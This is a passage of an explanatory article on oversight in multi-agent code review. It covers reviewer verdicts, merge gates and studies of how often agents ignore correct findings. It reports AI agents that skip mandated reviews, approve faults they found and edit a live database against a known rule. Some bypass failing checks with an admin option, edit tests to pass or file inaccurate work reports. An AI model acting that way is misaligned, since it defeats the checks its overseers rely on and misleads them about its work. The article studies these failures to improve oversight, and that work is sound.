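# When a coding agent overrides its reviewer: failures and oversight in multi-agent code review

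## What is an agent review pipeline, and who decides when its agents disagree?

In an agent review pipeline, one AI agent writes or changes code and another inspects the result before it goes into use. An AI agent here is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, edit them and run commands. Human software teams work in a similar way, with a colleague reading a programmer's change before it joins the product. As in those teams, the author and the reviewer sometimes disagree, and someone or something has to decide whether the code goes ahead.

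There is little published data on how such disagreements end in working pipelines. Most public information about how these systems work comes from vendors' documentation and practitioners' reports, though there are also a few controlled studies.

### The roles

The *coding agent* writes the code. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists similar roles under different names, including Programmer in AgentCoder, Engineer in MetaGPT and Developer in ChatDev. The *reviewer*, which some builders call a QA agent or an evaluator, inspects the work. Each problem it reports is a *finding*, and its overall decision (pass, fail, or needs a human) is its *verdict*. A *fixer* changes the code in response to findings, and is often the coding agent itself.

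The *orchestrator* assigns tasks, receives reports and decides what happens next. It can be an ordinary program or an AI agent itself. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) contrasts systems that have a fixed order of roles with systems in which a central orchestrator picks the next agent at each step. A fixed order at least ensures that the review step runs, whereas an orchestrator that chooses freely may never call the reviewer.

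The case for a separate reviewer is that agents tend to be bad at checking their own work. The AI company Anthropic published a first-person account of building applications with three agents: a planner that turned a short request into a specification, a generator that wrote the code and an evaluator that clicked through the running application as a user would. Agents rated their own output highly even when a person could see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, since it too was a language model, but its builder found it much easier to make the evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. In the account's one direct comparison, a single agent and the three-agent system each built a program for making video games. Only the three-agent version responded to the player's input, and it cost more than twenty times as much. This was a single run,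 and the planner may have contributed as much to the improvement as the evaluator did.

### Pull requests, tests and merging

A software project keeps its code in a repository, and the official copy is the main branch. Developers usually work on a separate branch instead of editing the main branch directly. They then open a *pull request* on a service such as GitHub, where many projects store their code. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. On the pull request's page, people and programs can read the changed lines, comment on them and ask for revisions. To *merge* the pull request is to accept its changes into the main branch.

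Automated tests run alongside this. A test is a small program that runs one part of the product and compares the result with the expected one, so it can only catch a fault that somebody thought to test for. Projects can also set up a *merge gate*, a check separate from the agents that code must pass before it can enter the main branch. A common gate requires certain tests to pass.

### One change under three designs

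Suppose a company runs an online invoicing service and asks a coding agent to add an endpoint (an address on the company's server where other programs can send requests) that returns an invoice as a file. The agent's code checks that the user is logged in but not that the invoice belongs to them, so any customer can read another customer's invoices by changing the invoice number in the address. The tests pass because each one logs in as the invoice's owner. The reviewer reports the missing permission check as a blocking finding and returns the verdict "fail".

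In the simplest design, the reviewer reports its findings to the coding agent, which decides what to do about them. GitHub's Copilot coding agent works this way before any person is involved. GitHub explains that the agent runs Copilot code review on its own changes and revises them before it opens the pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), the agent "attempts to resolve" whatever the checks find and then summarises its actions in the pull request.

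In that position, the coding agent could read the finding about the invoices, decide that the login check is enough and leave the code unchanged. It also writes the summary, so a person reading the pull request might learn only that the agent had considered the review feedback. The full exchange would still be in the session logs. GitHub does not report that Copilot behaves like this, but it is possible because the agent that wrote the code both decides what to do about the finding and reports that decision.

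An orchestrator is a more natural judge because it did not write the code. It can send the finding to a fixer, call for a second review or pass the dispute to a person, which is known as *escalation*. But the reviewer's verdict must then pass through another agent. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a main agent can start a reviewer as a subagent, and it receives only the subagent's final message. Anthropic warns that the main agent may summarise that message in its own response unless its instructions tell it to keep the wording. A finding such as "Any customer can read any invoice" could become "some suggestions on access control". Subagents also run in the background by default, and the main agent waits only when its next action needs the report, so an orchestrator that does not treat the review as necessary to that action can move on before the verdict arrives.

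When the orchestrator is a plain program, the danger comes from its rules. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a minimal pipeline for a controlled study. An executor produces a solution, a reviewer accepts or rejects it with a written critique, and the executor revises once after a rejection. The revision becomes the final answer without another review, and an empty or unreadable review counts as an acceptance. These rules are sensible in an experiment, where the researchers flag every unreadable review and report how often one occurs. In a company's pipeline, the same rules would let the invoice endpoint through if the reviewer's message was garbled or the single revision didn't address the critique. Either outcome would be an *override*, meaning that the work goes ahead against a verdict or a blocking finding, even though no agent would have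 decided to do so.

An orchestrator can apply stricter rules. In Anthropic's three-agent system, the evaluator graded each stage of the work against several criteria, each with a hard threshold. If any score fell below its threshold, the stage failed and the generator received detailed feedback on what went wrong.

In the remaining design, a merge gate decides instead of the agents. If the gate depends on the reviewer's verdict, the reviewer has a *binding verdict*, and the endpoint stays out of the main branch, whatever the coding agent thinks of the finding, until the reviewer passes a corrected version or someone with authority lifts the block. The weak point is the connection between the verdict and the gate. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for a product that inspects pull requests, describes severity labels for findings, the highest of which marks a bug that the author should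 fix before merging. Yet the product's check always finishes with a "neutral" result, which never blocks a merge, including when the review crashes or runs out of time. The invoice endpoint could therefore receive the most serious label and still merge. A team that wants a gate has to write its own step to read the count of serious findings. Even a required check can fail to block a merge, since GitHub's *Status checks* notes that a skipped job reports "Success".

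### What a reviewer may do

These designs differ in who decides, and reviewers also differ in what they can do. The weakest power is to comment, where the reviewer reports a finding and lets someone else decide what to do about it. A *veto* lets the reviewer block a change but not alter it. *Rewrite authority* lets the reviewer replace the coding agent's work with its own version.

GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists "Comment", "Approve" and "Request changes" as the decisions open to human reviewers. Only "Request changes" means the reviewer is asking the author to address something before merging. Approval is a separate power to let work through, and since September 2026 GitHub has allowed administrators to grant it to Copilot.

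What an AI reviewer can do depends largely on the tools its builder gives it. Anthropic's toolkit documentation gives the example of a code reviewer that can read and search files but not edit them. Such a reviewer can comment, and can veto a change if the orchestrator or the gate enforces its verdict. Anthropic's review command has an option that applies the findings to the working copy of the code as soon as the review ends, so the reviewer also makes the fixes. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* describes a middle course, in which a person tags Claude, the company's model, on a particular review comment and Claude pushes the fix. The pull request keeps a record of both.

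The choice between a veto and rewrite authority matters most when the reviewer is wrong about the fault or how to fix it. Suppose a reviewer with rewrite authority fixes the leak in the invoice endpoint by restricting downloads to administrators. Customers can then no longer download their own invoices, and no second agent checks the new version unless the pipeline sends it back for review. With a veto, the reviewer could have blocked the endpoint and left the repair to the coding agent, which had the original request to work from. A mistaken veto can still cause delays and needless changes to good code, but it does not by itself put the reviewer's untested code into the product.

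### From a correct finding to a repaired fault

Even a reviewer with ample powers improves the code only if three steps succeed in order. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls them detection, uptake and repair. The reviewer must correctly flag a real problem, the finding must change the work carried forward, and that change must remove the problem. This sequence also applies to code, but the paper's measurements do not transfer directly because they come from a controlled study of competition mathematics.

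In the invoice endpoint example, detection fails if the reviewer notices the login check and looks no further. Uptake fails if the reviewer reports the fault but the code stays the same. A failure of repair is harder to spot because the code has changed. The coding agent might add a check that the invoice exists and reply that it has dealt with the finding, while every customer's bills remain as exposed as before. Yang and colleagues therefore treat a changed answer as necessary for using a critique, but not as proof that the solver used it well.

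The chance that review repairs a given fault is then a product:

P(repaired through review) = P(detected) × P(uptake, given detection) × P(repair, given uptake)

In an invented example, a reviewer detects 90% of faults, its correct findings change the code 40% of the time, and 70% of those changes work. Review then repairs about 25% of the faults. A reviewer that detected every fault would raise that only to 28%, while keeping the original reviewer and acting on 90% of its correct findings would raise it to about 57%. A team that measures only how well its reviewer finds bugs can miss that most of the benefit is lost later, when correct findings don't change the code.

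In their mathematics study, Yang and colleagues compared a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer with a group of three peers who discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The pipeline's reviewer raised fewer false alarms, but its correct critiques changed the next answer much less often. In the pipeline, a critique arrived as separate advice, which the executor could acknowledge while keeping its answer. In the group, the critique was part of the common discussion, and any peer could block the answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

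A binding verdict mainly affects whether the coding agent acts on the reviewer's findings. If the reviewer also inspects each new version, the verdict can help keep failed repairs out of the main branch, but it can't stop faults the reviewer misses.

### How common advisory review is

In *advisory review*, the coding agent or orchestrator may ignore the reviewer's verdict. Human developers can work under the same arrangement. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Copilot Code Reviews*, undated guidance for developers on its staff-identity service, calls Copilot's feedback "advisory" and states that merging does not require Copilot's approval. Developers judge whether each suggestion applies, then either update the code or resolve the comment, with a justification where appropriate. This is reasonable because the guidance keeps human review, security review and testing in place, so other people will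 check the code anyway. Advisory review is harder to justify when a coding agent takes the developer's place and no person checks its work.

It is uncertain how many organisations have gone that far. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed every question. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in the second result. The 47% figure also doesn't show whether a separate agent did the reviewing or whether the agent that wrote the code had to act on the review.

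Among the survey's respondents, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. Public records contain less evidence of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), an observational study, found no recorded review on 61% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, and agents wrote 72% of the review comments that did exist. Both results can be true, because the survey covered a different population and a maintainer can read a change carefully without leaving a comment.

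LeadDev also asked who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it.

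## How often is a correct finding ignored?

The most direct measurement comes from a mathematics study by Yang and colleagues, in which two thirds of the reviewer's correct warnings did not change the next answer. For coding agents working on real pull requests, the evidence is indirect, and how often they ignore correct findings is unknown.

### The Argonne experiment

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of using gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's downloadable model, on 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH. This collection contains olympiad-level mathematics problems with known answers, in ten tiers of difficulty. Every agent ran on the same model.

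In the simplest setup, the model answered once. In the second, a single agent had up to three attempts and received a hint after each wrong answer. The third was a pipeline of planner, executor and reviewer. The reviewer had to end its message with a tag that sent the problem back to the planner or the executor, or approved the answer for submission. The pipeline also had up to three attempts, with up to two of these rounds in each.

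The fourth was the group of three peers, who took turns discussing their shared answer before each could approve, reject or revise it.

An evaluator, again gpt-oss-120b, then compared each submitted answer with the reference answer without seeing the agents' reasoning. As a check, two other models marked the same submissions and disagreed with the evaluator on about 4% and 6% of them. Disagreement rose to nearly 10% on the hardest problems that the pipeline and the peers attempted, where it is harder to tell whether two expressions are equivalent.

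Agents solved more problems when they worked together. The model solved 56.8% of the problems in one attempt, the single agent with retries 78.8%, the pipeline 85.2% and the peer group 89.2%. Collaboration added at most about two percentage points on the two easiest tiers, but on tiers six to nine the pipeline solved 10 to 16 points more than the single agent, and the peer group 14 to 20 points more. Collaboration also used more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The single agent generated about 48,000 per problem, the pipeline about 400,000 and the peer group about 616,000.

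### How the researchers counted ignored critique

A pass rate can't show whether a pipeline failed because the reviewer missed an error or because the executor did nothing about it. Yang and colleagues therefore report three further rates:

neglect rate = wrong first answers that stayed the same ÷ all wrong first answers

coupling rate = correct warnings followed by a different answer ÷ all correct warnings

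reviewer-guided repair rate = correct warnings followed by a correct answer ÷ all correct warnings

The study measures uptake with the coupling rate, which covers only the answer immediately after the warning. The neglect rate instead compares the first and last answers within an attempt.

A warning counts as correct if the answer it flags is wrong, even if the reviewer's reason is mistaken. An executor therefore lowers the coupling rate when it dismisses a bad explanation of a real error, although dismissing it might be reasonable. The equivalent in code review would be to count every rejection of a faulty change as a correct finding, whether or not the reviewer had located the fault.

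The formula for the neglect rate includes all wrong first answers, although one passage in the paper describes the rate as covering those the reviewer flagged. The pipeline's reviewer missed about a quarter of the errors, so some of the "neglect" is a failure of detection. The coupling rate better measures how often a correct warning had no effect.

### What happened to the wrong answers

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise than the peer group's. When it called for a revision, the answer was wrong 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% among the peers. Yet its correct warnings changed the next answer in only 1,766 of 5,253 cases (33.6%), compared with 4,876 of 5,214 (93.5%) among the peers. The rate of reviewer-guided repair was 5.1% in the pipeline and 28.6% among the peers.

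Out of every 100 wrong first answers, the two designs ended an attempt with roughly these results:

| Result | Pipeline | Three peers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same wrong answer | 49 | 26 |
| Different answer, still wrong | 40 | 48 |
| Correct answer | 11 | 26 |

The peers left fewer errors untouched and fixed more than twice as many. They also made more changes that didn't work, so most of their wrong answers stayed wrong even though they acted on nearly every finding.

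If that quarter applies evenly, the reviewer might have missed errors in as many as 25 of the pipeline's 49 unchanged answers. For the rest, it would have given warnings that had no lasting effect. In one case, the reviewer wrote a corrected final answer, but the pipeline still submitted the old one. In a similar case among the peers, a critique replaced the shared answer before the group voted on it.

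The difference didn't depend on a few unusual problems. On tiers six to nine, correct warnings changed the pipeline's next answer 32% to 37% of the time and the peers' next answer 93% to 96% of the time. When the researchers recounted the changes under stricter rules for deciding whether two answers were the same, the pipeline's rate moved by less than half a percentage point and the peers' rate stayed the same.

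Low uptake explains only part of the gap in repairs. Dividing the repair rate by the coupling rate gives a rough estimate of how often a changed answer was correct, although the two rates may not cover exactly the same cases. The estimate is about 15% for the pipeline and 31% for the peers. If the pipeline had changed its answer as often as the peers did, with the same 15% success rate, it would have repaired about 14% of the errors its reviewer caught. That is nearly three times its actual rate but half the peers' rate.

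The peers' 93.5% partly results from their rule that everyone must approve, and doesn't show that they were more persuasive or more open to criticism. The pipeline's looser arrangement let it keep its correct answers more often after false alarms.

### Two attempts to raise uptake

The researchers then changed how the critique reached the executor and reran all 4,181 problems, keeping the model, the reviewer's instructions and the number of attempts the same.

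In the first variation, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence such as "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted ..." before giving a revised answer. Neglect rose from 0.488 to 0.792, and the share of problems solved fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the executor could satisfy the instruction just by writing the sentence. They tested only one wording, so a different requirement, such as quoting the changed line, might work better.

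In the second variation, the reviewer's critique appeared in the executor's main working context, next to the current answer, instead of in a separate advice field. The share of problems solved rose to 86.3%.

| Design | Problems solved | Neglect rate | Coupling rate | Reviewer-guided repair rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary pipeline | 85.2% | 0.488 | 0.336 | 0.051 |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 0.792 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
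| Critique in working context | 86.3% | 0.698 | 0.247 | 0.044 |
| Three peers | 89.2% | 0.262 | 0.935 | 0.286 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives coupling rates of 0.175 and 0.227 for the two variations, which leaves the pattern the same.)

Placing the critique in the working context made all three review measures worse than in the ordinary pipeline, and neglect rose from 0.488 to 0.698. Yang and colleagues conclude that presenting critique more directly partly improves follow-through, which is true in comparison with forced acknowledgement but not with the ordinary pipeline. The version with critique in the working context solved about 46 more problems, but the figures don't show that it did so by acting on more of the reviewer's correct warnings.

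The researchers say the change may have helped the executor solve some problems before they reached the group of cases that these rates measure, leaving a harder set of wrong answers. This is plausible, and it would mean that the rates for different versions of the pipeline aren't strictly comparable. It also weakens the case for treating the second variation as a remedy for ignored findings.

In this experiment, the executor changed its answer less often when it had to acknowledge the critique. This is the more useful result for code review because some pipelines ask the coding agent to reply to every finding. A complete set of replies is therefore poor evidence that the agent acted on the findings unless someone also checks the code.

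Yang and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline just needed more rounds of review. A version that allowed more revision before each submission solved 86.3% of the problems and used about 557,000 tokens per problem. The extra rounds helped a little, but the peers still solved more.

### A second model and the limits of the result

A smaller repeat of the experiment used the same evaluator and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on 835 of the problems. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise, at 0.881 against 0.722 for the peers, and the gap in uptake was even wider. Correct warnings changed the next answer 9.2% of the time in the pipeline and 74.2% of the time among the peers. The rate of reviewer-guided repair was 0.9% in the pipeline and 17.4% among the peers.

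This time, though, the pipeline solved 65.6% of the problems, compared with 58.7% for the peers and 60.5% for the single agent with retries. The pipeline and the single agent were less than a percentage point apart on their first submissions, and most of the pipeline's lead came in later attempts, after the evaluator had rejected an answer. The peers acted on most of the correct criticism in their reviews but still did worse than the single agent, so high uptake doesn't guarantee a better result. Their reviews also contained more false alarms than the pipeline's, and acting on those can do damage.

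The pipeline and the peer group differed in their prompts, agent memory and number of rounds as well as their approval rule, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It also doesn't show whether the executor failed to take in the critique or understood it but gave more weight to its own reasoning.

Mathematics also differs from code in ways that could raise or lower the rate. Each math problem has one final answer, so a change is easy to detect, whereas a coding agent can edit a file without fixing the fault, or fix only half of what the reviewer described. A coding agent can also often run the program to test a finding, which the executor in this study couldn't do. A failing test might lead the agent to accept a finding it would otherwise dismiss, but a passing test might lead it to dismiss a correct one.

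Yang and colleagues expect the distinction between detection, uptake and repair to apply to other fields more readily than the exact rates they found. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond to criticism differently. The 33.6% figure is best read as evidence that a pipeline can waste most of a good reviewer's work.

### Ignored input in the MAST taxonomy

An earlier, broader project is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in March 2025. It lists fourteen ways multi-agent systems fail, in three groups: poor specification or system design, misalignment between agents, and failures to verify the work or stop at the right time.

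Accounts of its method differ, probably because the project grew. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review from the following month, describes expert annotators who studied five open-source systems on 150 tasks. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives more than 200 traces (records of what the agents wrote and did) from seven systems. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems, including ChatDev, in which agents play the roles of a software company.

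According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, verification accounted for 21.3% of the failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9% and specification for 41.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives a finer breakdown:

| Kind of failure | Share |
|---|---:|
| Ignored another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Stopped too early | 6.2% |
| No verification, or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
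| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |

The paper presents these as rates from runs of its own agents, although they may be MAST's original figures. Either way, ignored input looks rare compared with the three verification failures, which total 23.5%.

The 1.9% is compatible with the Argonne result because the two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues measured how many correct warnings had no effect, while a MAST share is the proportion of all failures that fit a particular description. If a system has no reviewer, or its reviewer approves everything, its agents have no findings to ignore. Ignored input can therefore account for a small share of failures even when any given finding is likely to go unused.

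The labels may also split relevant cases across categories. An agent that agrees with a critique but leaves its work unchanged could fall under "reasoning-action mismatch", which has a 13.2% share in the same breakdown. That category covers many other situations, so its share isn't a better estimate.

What the breakdown does suggest is that weak checking was a more common problem in these systems than ignored checking.

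MAST's original traces come from models that are now at least a year and a half old, so its percentages may also be out of date. Cemri and colleagues argued that better models wouldn't be enough, because capable agents can still fail in a badly organised system. That may well be true, but the balance of failures may still have shifted as models improved.

The project's evidence is also limited by the kinds of system it studied. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a newer taxonomy, points out that MAST's agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When one company's review bot comments on the work of another company's agent, the two may share neither. The newer taxonomy has a category for delegating a task and then failing to use the result. It matches this category to MAST's "ignored other agent's input" and treats it as a problem in both settings.

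### Evidence from pull requests

Public pull requests offer limited evidence of a real-world rate. GitHub keeps the comments and the later edits, but most agent-written pull requests have no comment that an agent could ignore. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no recorded review comments on 90.6% of those it examined.

AI agents now review a large number of pull requests written by other AI agents. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found AI reviews on 248,641 of about 2.8 million pull requests by coding agents, or 8.8%. The number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third. In most cases, the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted the comments and measured how quickly they arrived, but didn't trace whether anyone acted on them.

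*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often a correct finding is ignored. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each about a particular block of changed code. In 928 of these conversations, an AI agent reviewed code that an agent had written, and in 94% of those the same agent did both. The researchers looked for a later edit that addressed a comment and remained in the merged code.

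Such an edit followed the agent's first review, with no further discussion, in 30.9% of the conversations. At most about 15% of the conversations continued past that point, so the total share with such an edit is between about 31% and 46%. When people reviewed code written by other people, 47.6% of conversations led to a related change after the first round of review.

The remaining conversations can't be treated as ignored findings, because the researchers didn't test whether each comment was correct. Many AI comments aren't worth following. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews they answered from one AI product. A conversation also counts as having no related change if the pull request closed without merging. The measure doesn't require the coding agent to have made the edit, so a person may have made it in some of the successful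 cases.

The dataset includes a clear example of an agent agreeing to a request without carrying it out. A reviewer asked the agent to move some changes into a separate pull request, and the agent said it would. When the reviewer asked where the new pull request was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. This is only one exchange, and the reviewer was human, but anyone counting replies would have taken the agent's first reply as a sign that it had followed the request.

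Other studies record how pull requests ended, which is weaker evidence about individual findings. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 364 merged pull requests from coding agents. In 28 (7.7%), a reviewer gave feedback and the agent made all the revisions. In another 28, a reviewer added changes directly. The researchers saw neither pattern in 79.1% of the sample, but that group could include both work that received no criticism and work whose author ignored it. The study also excluded pull requests without human comments, where a bot's verdict would matter most.

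Copilot revised its own work after feedback in 13 of 49 merged pull requests, while OpenAI's Codex did so in none of 167. Projects use the two products differently, and other data suggest that Codex's pull requests rarely receive comments, so this difference doesn't show that Codex ignores reviewers.

*On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests* (Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) examines 7,416 bot comments on 4,532 agent-written pull requests, about two thirds of which merged. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to finish, and their comments tended to be less relevant to the code. Pull requests with more relevant comments were very slightly less likely to merge, perhaps because bots make more relevant comments on bad code. We can't tell from a merge whether the findings were ignored, since a project can accept a pull request after its author has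 fixed all of them or none.

Counting unanswered comments would give a misleading rate, because some comments, such as status notices, contain no finding for an agent to ignore. In their data, more than half of the comments fell outside the usual types of review feedback, and many were automatic output or status notices.

Calculating a usable rate of ignored correct findings in production would require findings confirmed as correct, and a record of whether the coding agent changed the relevant code and whether the change worked. None of these studies of public projects has all three, though companies that run coding agents may have the necessary logs. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing how well different reviewers detect them and whether the repairs are correct. If such a test also recorded the coding agent's next edit after each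 correct finding, it could directly measure how often agents act on those findings.

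## Why does an agent set aside a finding it has read?

Nobody has shown why an agent sets aside a finding it has read. The best-described cases are practitioners' reports about a reviewer, an orchestrator and a coding agent. In these cases, an agent had a finding or a rule available and went ahead anyway, but the reasons come from the people involved or from what the agent said afterwards. Controlled experiments on related behaviour make some explanations more likely than others.

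### A reviewer that approved faults it had found

The engineer who built Anthropic's three-agent system described the first case in March 2026. In early runs, the evaluator found real problems in the application, then overruled itself by deciding that they weren't a big deal and approving the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs, but that is a separate failure of detection.

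In the invoice example, such a reviewer might note that any customer can open any invoice, add that few people would think to change the number in the address, and return "pass". The coding agent would then have no failing verdict to ignore, and a merge gate would let the change through.

To fix this, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, found judgements that differed from their own, and rewrote its prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then, the finished applications had small layout faults, some awkward interactions, and bugs in deeply nested features that the evaluator hadn't tested thoroughly. Hard pass thresholds can't fully correct for leniency, because a lenient evaluator can also score too generously.

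The logs showed that the evaluator changed its mind, but not why. Anthropic infers that the cause was language models' leniency towards each other's work. It doesn't report how often the evaluator excused a fault, or whether it was stricter with code written by people. The early prompt may instead have given the evaluator too little guidance on which faults were serious. The improvement after the prompt changed fits both explanations.

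### An orchestrator that never called the reviewer

Superpowers is a plugin that gives coding agents written procedures, called skills. Under one of these, *Subagent-Driven Development*, the main agent should hand each task to a fresh subagent and then have the result reviewed twice, first against the specification and then for code quality.

The report of a skipped review comes from the user moskhome5, in *subagent-driven-development*, issue 995 on the project's GitHub page. The user was building a web feature with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the orchestrator. Claude Code didn't start a reviewer for any of the eight tasks. It justified skipping the first four reviews by calling the tasks "trivial JSON edits", and for the next three it relied on checklists the subagents had filled in about their own work. The report gives no reason for the eighth.

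Several subagents worked at the same time on files that depended on one another. One file looked for a page element under a different name than another file had given it, so the parts didn't work together. The subagents reported that everything passed and was ready to commit. According to moskhome5, they were right about their own pieces but missed the failures between them.

Claude set aside the instruction to run a reviewer, so there was no finding to override. The reviews might not have caught these bugs anyway, because a reviewer who compared each file only with its own task might approve two files that didn't match each other. The user believes that loading the page for 30 seconds after each task would have exposed every bug.

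Claude's reasons are less certain than its actions, because the report doesn't make clear whether Claude offered the excuses during the work or only afterwards, when the user confronted it. The user offered to share the full transcript but didn't attach it to the report.

Relying on the checklists was risky in any case. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 developer sessions and found that an agent's account of its work mentioned only about one action in eleven.

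Outright pretence seems less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes small coding tasks, each with a shortcut that made the work look finished. In twelve runs, most of the fourteen agent configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. An overconfident or incomplete report is therefore more likely than an invented one to mislead an orchestrator that relies on self-reports.

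After the failure, moskhome5 added a rule to the project's instruction file. A separate agent must now read the changed files after every coding task, even "trivial" ones. The user says this is working for now. The rule removes one reason for skipping the review, but like the original instruction, it works only if Claude follows it. The *Subagent-Driven Development* skill has also changed. A copy from September 2026 has one review after each task and a broader review of the whole branch at the end, which is better suited to finding mismatches between files.

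### A known rule broken during a concert

The third case involves an explicit rule and a person in a hurry. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building Zabriskie, an app for following live music, with AI coding agents. On 2 April 2026 a band was on stage, but the app still listed the show as scheduled. Meiklejohn told Claude Code that the show was happening and the app wasn't working.

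The agent obtained the address of the live database and changed the show's status directly. This broke a project rule that all database changes must go through migrations, which are scripts kept with the code. Meiklejohn had told the agent this rule several times, and it was in the agent's stored memory. The change also removed the only chance to test the underlying repair, which was that night's show.

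When Meiklejohn asked the agent why it had broken the rule, it said it had prioritised urgency and an immediate result. He hypothesises that when an agent perceives urgency, it favours visible progress over correct process.

Other incidents in the project were closer to overriding a reviewer. When Meiklejohn reported faults in the live app, the agent sometimes used an administrator option to bypass failing automated checks. A failing check is much like a blocking finding, although it comes from a program.

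Meiklejohn's log contains 64 incidents. In 19 of them the agent knew a rule and broke it, and in 31 it released work without testing it. An incident can belong to both groups. The log can't show how much urgency matters, because it doesn't record how often the agent followed the rules under pressure or how many calm sessions went well. Meiklejohn also had the agent log and classify its own mistakes, so some of the evidence depends on the agent's judgement.

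### Does pressure make agents break rules?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) supports Meiklejohn's hypothesis, though its controlled study was about office purchasing rather than code review. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. Their instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, and suppliers that met it charged nearly twice as much as those that didn't.

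When the regulation was described neutrally and enforcement was weak, every model chose a compliant supplier at most 9% of the time after an employee cited an urgent deadline. Some had rarely done so without the deadline (Grok 4.1 Fast did 8% of the time), but gpt-oss-120b fell from at least 84% to 9%. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, brought one model back to 100%, while the others reached between 0% and 45%.

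The deadline also gave the models a practical reason to break the rule, since compliant suppliers took seven or eight days to deliver and the others took two or three. A direct database edit is also faster than a migration. These results don't show that urgent language would have the same effect if following the rule took no extra time.

Evidence from coding is more mixed. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small programming tasks. Each task had four tests that agreed with the specification and one that contradicted it, so a correct program couldn't pass all five. They told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted once every test passed. They counted an agent as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote code to satisfy the contradictory one.

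In one experiment, two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen in 69% and DeepSeek in 65%. Telling agents about repeated failures, threatening to shut them down, or telling them that a human would audit every change had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment didn't include a deadline or waiting users, so it doesn't directly contradict Meiklejohn.

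In a later, exploratory run with seven models, the researchers added one sentence saying that the specification took priority over the tests. The models didn't cheat in any of the 280 attempts. This suggests that they had been able to follow the specification, but treated passing the tests as more important when their instructions didn't rank the two. A coding agent told both to finish a feature and to "consider" the reviewer's findings faces a similar ambiguity.

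Pressure can also lead an agent to ask for help. In *GAIN* (2026), a test of decisions in which a goal conflicts with a norm, pressure raised the share of cases that GPT-5 referred to a person from 31% to between 54% and 72%. The agent in Meiklejohn's case could have asked for permission to edit the database, but Meiklejohn doesn't mention that it did.

### Four possible explanations

The finding may not have been in the agent's working context, the text the model receives when it decides what to do. The agent may have read the finding hours earlier, and an automatic summary of the conversation may then have dropped it. This can't explain Anthropic's evaluator if its finding and its approval came in the same stretch of reasoning. It could explain Meiklejohn's case, because a rule can be in an agent's stored memory without being in its working context when it acts.

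Lack of awareness explains few of the violations in the two controlled studies of rule-breaking. Okamoto and colleagues found that the models' stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of 6,743 violations. Ozer and Nti found that, for the three models that cheated in their main coding experiment, the reasoning included an acknowledgement of the conflict in 95% of runs. Making a finding more prominent may not be enough to make an agent act on it. When Yang and colleagues forced the executor to acknowledge critique in a mathematics experiment, final accuracy fell and follow-through didn't improve.

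The agent may instead give the finding less weight than its own reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this under favourable conditions. A model answered a question, and a second model that could see the correct answer explained the error without revealing the answer. The first model could then try again up to ten times, with all the earlier answers and feedback in its prompt.

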